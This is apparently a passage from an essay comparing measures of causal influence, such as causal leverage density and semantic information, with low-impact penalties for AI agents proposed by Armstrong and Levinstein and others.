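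Bartlett's leading example is the virus that causes covid-19, a few molecules that disrupted the lives of almost everyone on Earth. Its genome has about 30,000 letters, or 60,000 bits. Scrambling all of them gives a density of at most 0.000017, less than one eighteen-thousandth of the lamp switch's. Scrambling a single crucial letter would give a higher density, but because a letter is two bits, that density could not exceed 0.27. Bartlett also suggests that AI researchers could apply the measure to a neural network's weights to see how far they might change the course of humanity. A large model has trillions of bits of weights, so scrambling all of them would give a density of less than one trillionth, however large the model's effect on humanity.

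Dropping viability also removes the distinction between good and bad effects. The Buddha's teachings and the covid genome are both examples of great causal power, and the formula doesn't distinguish the one people should welcome from the one they shouldn't. A measure of causal power doesn't need that distinction, but an influence penalty does, because otherwise it will penalize an agent as much for ending a pandemic as for starting one.

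As LuValle and colleagues show, this is close to the original measure. When they flip a bit half the time, the mutual information between the flip and what follows is exactly the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of outcomes. For the button, this mutual information is one bit, the same as the agent's empowerment. Causal leverage density was designed for other purposes, but using it as an impact penalty would reintroduce the problem that semantic information was supposed to solve.

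### Penalties on any change at all

AI safety researchers had already considered comparing futures in this way. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed a penalty on the difference between the world with an AI switched on and the world in which it never was. They saw that this would penalize every action, because the atoms end up in different places whatever the AI does, and the differences grow with time. They wanted the AI to have "no important impact".

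Causal leverage density has the same difficulty if the scientist describes the future in enough detail. Scratching a table leaves a permanent trace, so scrambling the decision to scratch it could also give 0.31. Lindner and colleagues similarly say that the measure of deviation must distinguish an agent that causes a hurricane from one that alters the weather slightly by moving around, because only the hurricane matters.

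Chaos is less of a problem than it first appears. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. They argue that this should count as low impact, because many trivial events could have swung the result. Comparing probabilities in advance gives the right answer here, since nobody could have predicted which food would favour which candidate.

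Armstrong and Levinstein considered several measures for separating important changes from the rest. One compares the two worlds only on a long list of variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI is penalized for changing the probability of any combination of their values. The penalty would count a blackout but not a lamp, as long as the list included the city's electricity use and left out the lamp. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes a later variant that compares such features with their values one step earlier.

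Another of their measures is the number of facts about the future that an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been switched on. It distinguishes the button from the lamp without a list of what matters. If the facts are the states of a million homes, checking one home is enough to detect the blackout, whereas an observer checking homes at random would have to look at half of them for an even chance of finding the altered lamp. But the measure counts traces whether or not they matter, so an AI that put a harmless sticker on every front door would score as high as one that cut the power.

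They also considered comparing the shapes of the two distributions abstractly, using features such as their averages and peaks, but warned that this gives "an extremely reduced understanding" of what the comparison involves. The warning applies equally to measuring the difference between futures with a single divergence.

Armstrong and Levinstein's most direct way of capturing importance is to use a large set of utility functions, chosen to cover roughly everything that people might care about. The penalty is the largest change in any function's expected utility that results from learning that the AI was on. A function that values having electricity would make the penalty for the blackout large. They suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, might choose the set, but people would already have to trust that system's judgement about human values.

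As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI penalty or safety monitor based on semantic information. Bartlett and colleagues describe applications including foragers, model planets, networks of coupled oscillators and synthetic cells. LuValle and colleagues include viability in a programme of future tests for life and agency, which they clearly distinguish from their demonstrated results.

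Heylighen's paper is the closest recent work on AI alignment, since it derives values from self-maintenance, but its practical conclusion is different. Heylighen argues that language models have absorbed human values from their training text, and that the task is to make sure they apply those values intelligently. On that view, an AI would judge the importance of a blackout much as a person does, by knowing what people use electricity for.
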